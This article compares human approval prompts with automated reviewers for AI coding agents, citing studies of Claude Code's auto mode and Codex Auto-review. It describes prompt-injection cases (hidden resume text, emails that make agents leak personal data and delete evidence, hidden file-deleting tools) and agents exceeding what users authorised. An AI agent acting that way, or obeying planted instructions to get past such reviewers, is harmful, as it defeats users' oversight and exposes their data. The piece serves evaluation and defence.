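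Having no code of their own to lose probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the human or automated reviewers blocked in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a measure of false alarms.

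### Noticing that an agent is compromised

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an agent has been compromised, rather than whether they approve its actions. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a resume led the agent to favor that candidate. In another, an email made the agent send personal information to an attacker and delete the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

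The study's best-known figure, an 8.6% detection rate, covers only participants who saw a single notice about risks at the start. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work, and 14.1% overall. Judging by the counts behind them, these rates are shares of tasks rather than of people. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed an attack. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so its comparison of the three warnings is less reliable than it looks.

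The interrupting alert was the closest of the three to an approval prompt, although participants only had to acknowledge it. It seemed to help most when participants could easily check the agent's work. With the alert, the share who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. The 50% and 15% figures are each based on about 20 attempts. Participants who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterward, and some thought the warnings meant the system was protecting them.

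### When reviewing is the whole job

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 unpaid volunteers as reviewers. Each approved or refused 12 actions, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

Two-thirds of the malicious requests looked harmless to a reviewer who didn't know the earlier steps. In the paper's main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

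Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

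In the invoice example, the last prompt showed, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Compared with the conventional prompt, this prompt more than halved unsafe approvals and doubled the time per decision.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence prompt led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the advantage may not be real. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

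The volunteers always saw accurate statements of the consequences. A real product would need software to work these out. In a separate test, the researchers' own monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the summary could easily approve one of the 13 violations that the monitor missed.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

With the conventional prompt, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers' task was harder in one respect, because the prompt often left out the evidence they needed, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command. The volunteers were also selective, approving 91.7% of the harmless actions.

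The share of dangerous requests probably explains much of the difference. A volunteer has good reason to stay suspicious when every second request is malicious, while a tester who has just approved 40 routine commands expects another routine one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The volunteers also had no other task, while Anthropic's testers were coding, so each prompt interrupted them and a refusal could slow their work. The two studies also differed in participants, commands and session length. Neither study varied one of these factors alone, so the results can't show how much each matters.

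Anthropic's figure is the better guide to how a developer answers prompts while working. Hossain and colleagues' results are closer to what a dedicated reviewer might achieve, but such a reviewer would rarely see equal numbers of harmless and dangerous actions. With the best prompt, volunteers refused 14.2% of harmless actions. At that rate, a reviewer who handled 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, would wrongly refuse about 142. Few teams would tolerate this, and the reviewer would soon start approving more requests.

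### What the person adds

Anthropic's study also shows how often both kinds of reviewer blocked the same command. The announcement gives the two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

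If a refusal by either reviewer stopped a command, the two together would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stops 89.0%, so adding the person raises the rate by only 0.6 percentage points and requires a prompt for every command.

The person adds so little partly because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only six. Some dangerous commands were probably harder to recognize than others.

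The result would be far worse if the person could overrule the software, as they could under MITRE's AML.M0029, which gives a human the final decision. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked, but they didn't know about the blocks, and a warning might have made many testers look again. The calculation applies to people who answer every prompt, so it doesn't measure the value of a person who sees only a few important ones.

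### How auto mode decides

Anthropic explained in March 2026 that Claude Code's auto mode skips review for tools that only read or search, actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules, and file edits inside the project. It doesn't apply broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program.

Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model that reviews them in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and can allow it. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

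The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents a compromised agent from arguing for its own action and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the reviewer. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". It rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so it can lose one if compaction removes the message that stated it, much as apparently happened with Summer Yue's agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

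### How often it is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any cases that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

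In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but read too much into the user's words. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer has to work out what the user meant, so more computing knowledge would not solve this problem.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by writing 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never saw. Of the actions it did see, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The results show that a user who gives vague instructions gets much less protection. They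 don't predict the miss rate in ordinary work, because the requests were ambiguous by design, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

Auto mode also has trouble when the danger lies inside a program the command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The agent and the reviewer both ran on other companies' models, so the results apply to auto mode's design rather than the product customers use.

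The researchers then replaced auto mode's reviewer with one that first runs each command in a sandbox, checks what changed, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. With the same underlying models, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0% on the broader set. The new reviewer blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Hossain's volunteers also did better when they saw more of an action's context and consequences, so human and automated reviewers both seem to do worse when prompts show little more than the request.

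### Anthropic's later evidence

The August announcement includes a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode's checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the checks had almost nothing to stop.

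Automated review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer, which OpenAI updated after the test. All the attacks came from a fixed set developed against an older Claude model. A real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current model.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

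These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The system could flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, it also flags dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience and in the work they did. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

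Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and it chose which comparisons to publish. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest flaws in the experiment to explain, but such flaws could much more easily reverse the result of the flagged-session comparison.

### Which products use it by default

Auto mode began as a research preview on March 24, 2026 and became generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default on August 14 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from release 2.1.283 onward. On October 22 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within days on Pro, Max and Team.

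OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but users have to turn it on. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex sent requests to the user by default in May 2026. In August, *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new command-line option for switching to the automated reviewer.

Auto-review handles only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

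In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, the system can see what the agent's tools returned, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted.

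### Willison's objection and the remaining role for people

When auto mode appeared in March, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a safeguard built on a model is unpredictable by nature, and he still preferred a sandbox. He also pointed out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages listed in a project's files. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, the agent installs the attacker's code through a permitted command.

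By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch, for example, a project whose instructions tell the agent to download test files with a tool that actually steals data. Wu, Chen and colleagues' hidden-tool results support his concern. Their remedy also relies on a sandbox, because the reviewer can safely watch a command run only if the command can't reach anything outside it.

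Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it said the 17% miss rate was arguably a step backward for users who carefully check every action, and in August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can follow this advice without leaving auto mode by writing a rule that makes Claude Code ask before certain actions, such as publishing code.

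The company's own study found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands, so this advice makes more sense if people review a few important actions carefully instead of answering dozens of routine prompts. They could plausibly catch more that way, since Hossain's volunteers did much better when reviewing was their only task, but none of the three human studies tested people who see only rare, high-stakes requests.
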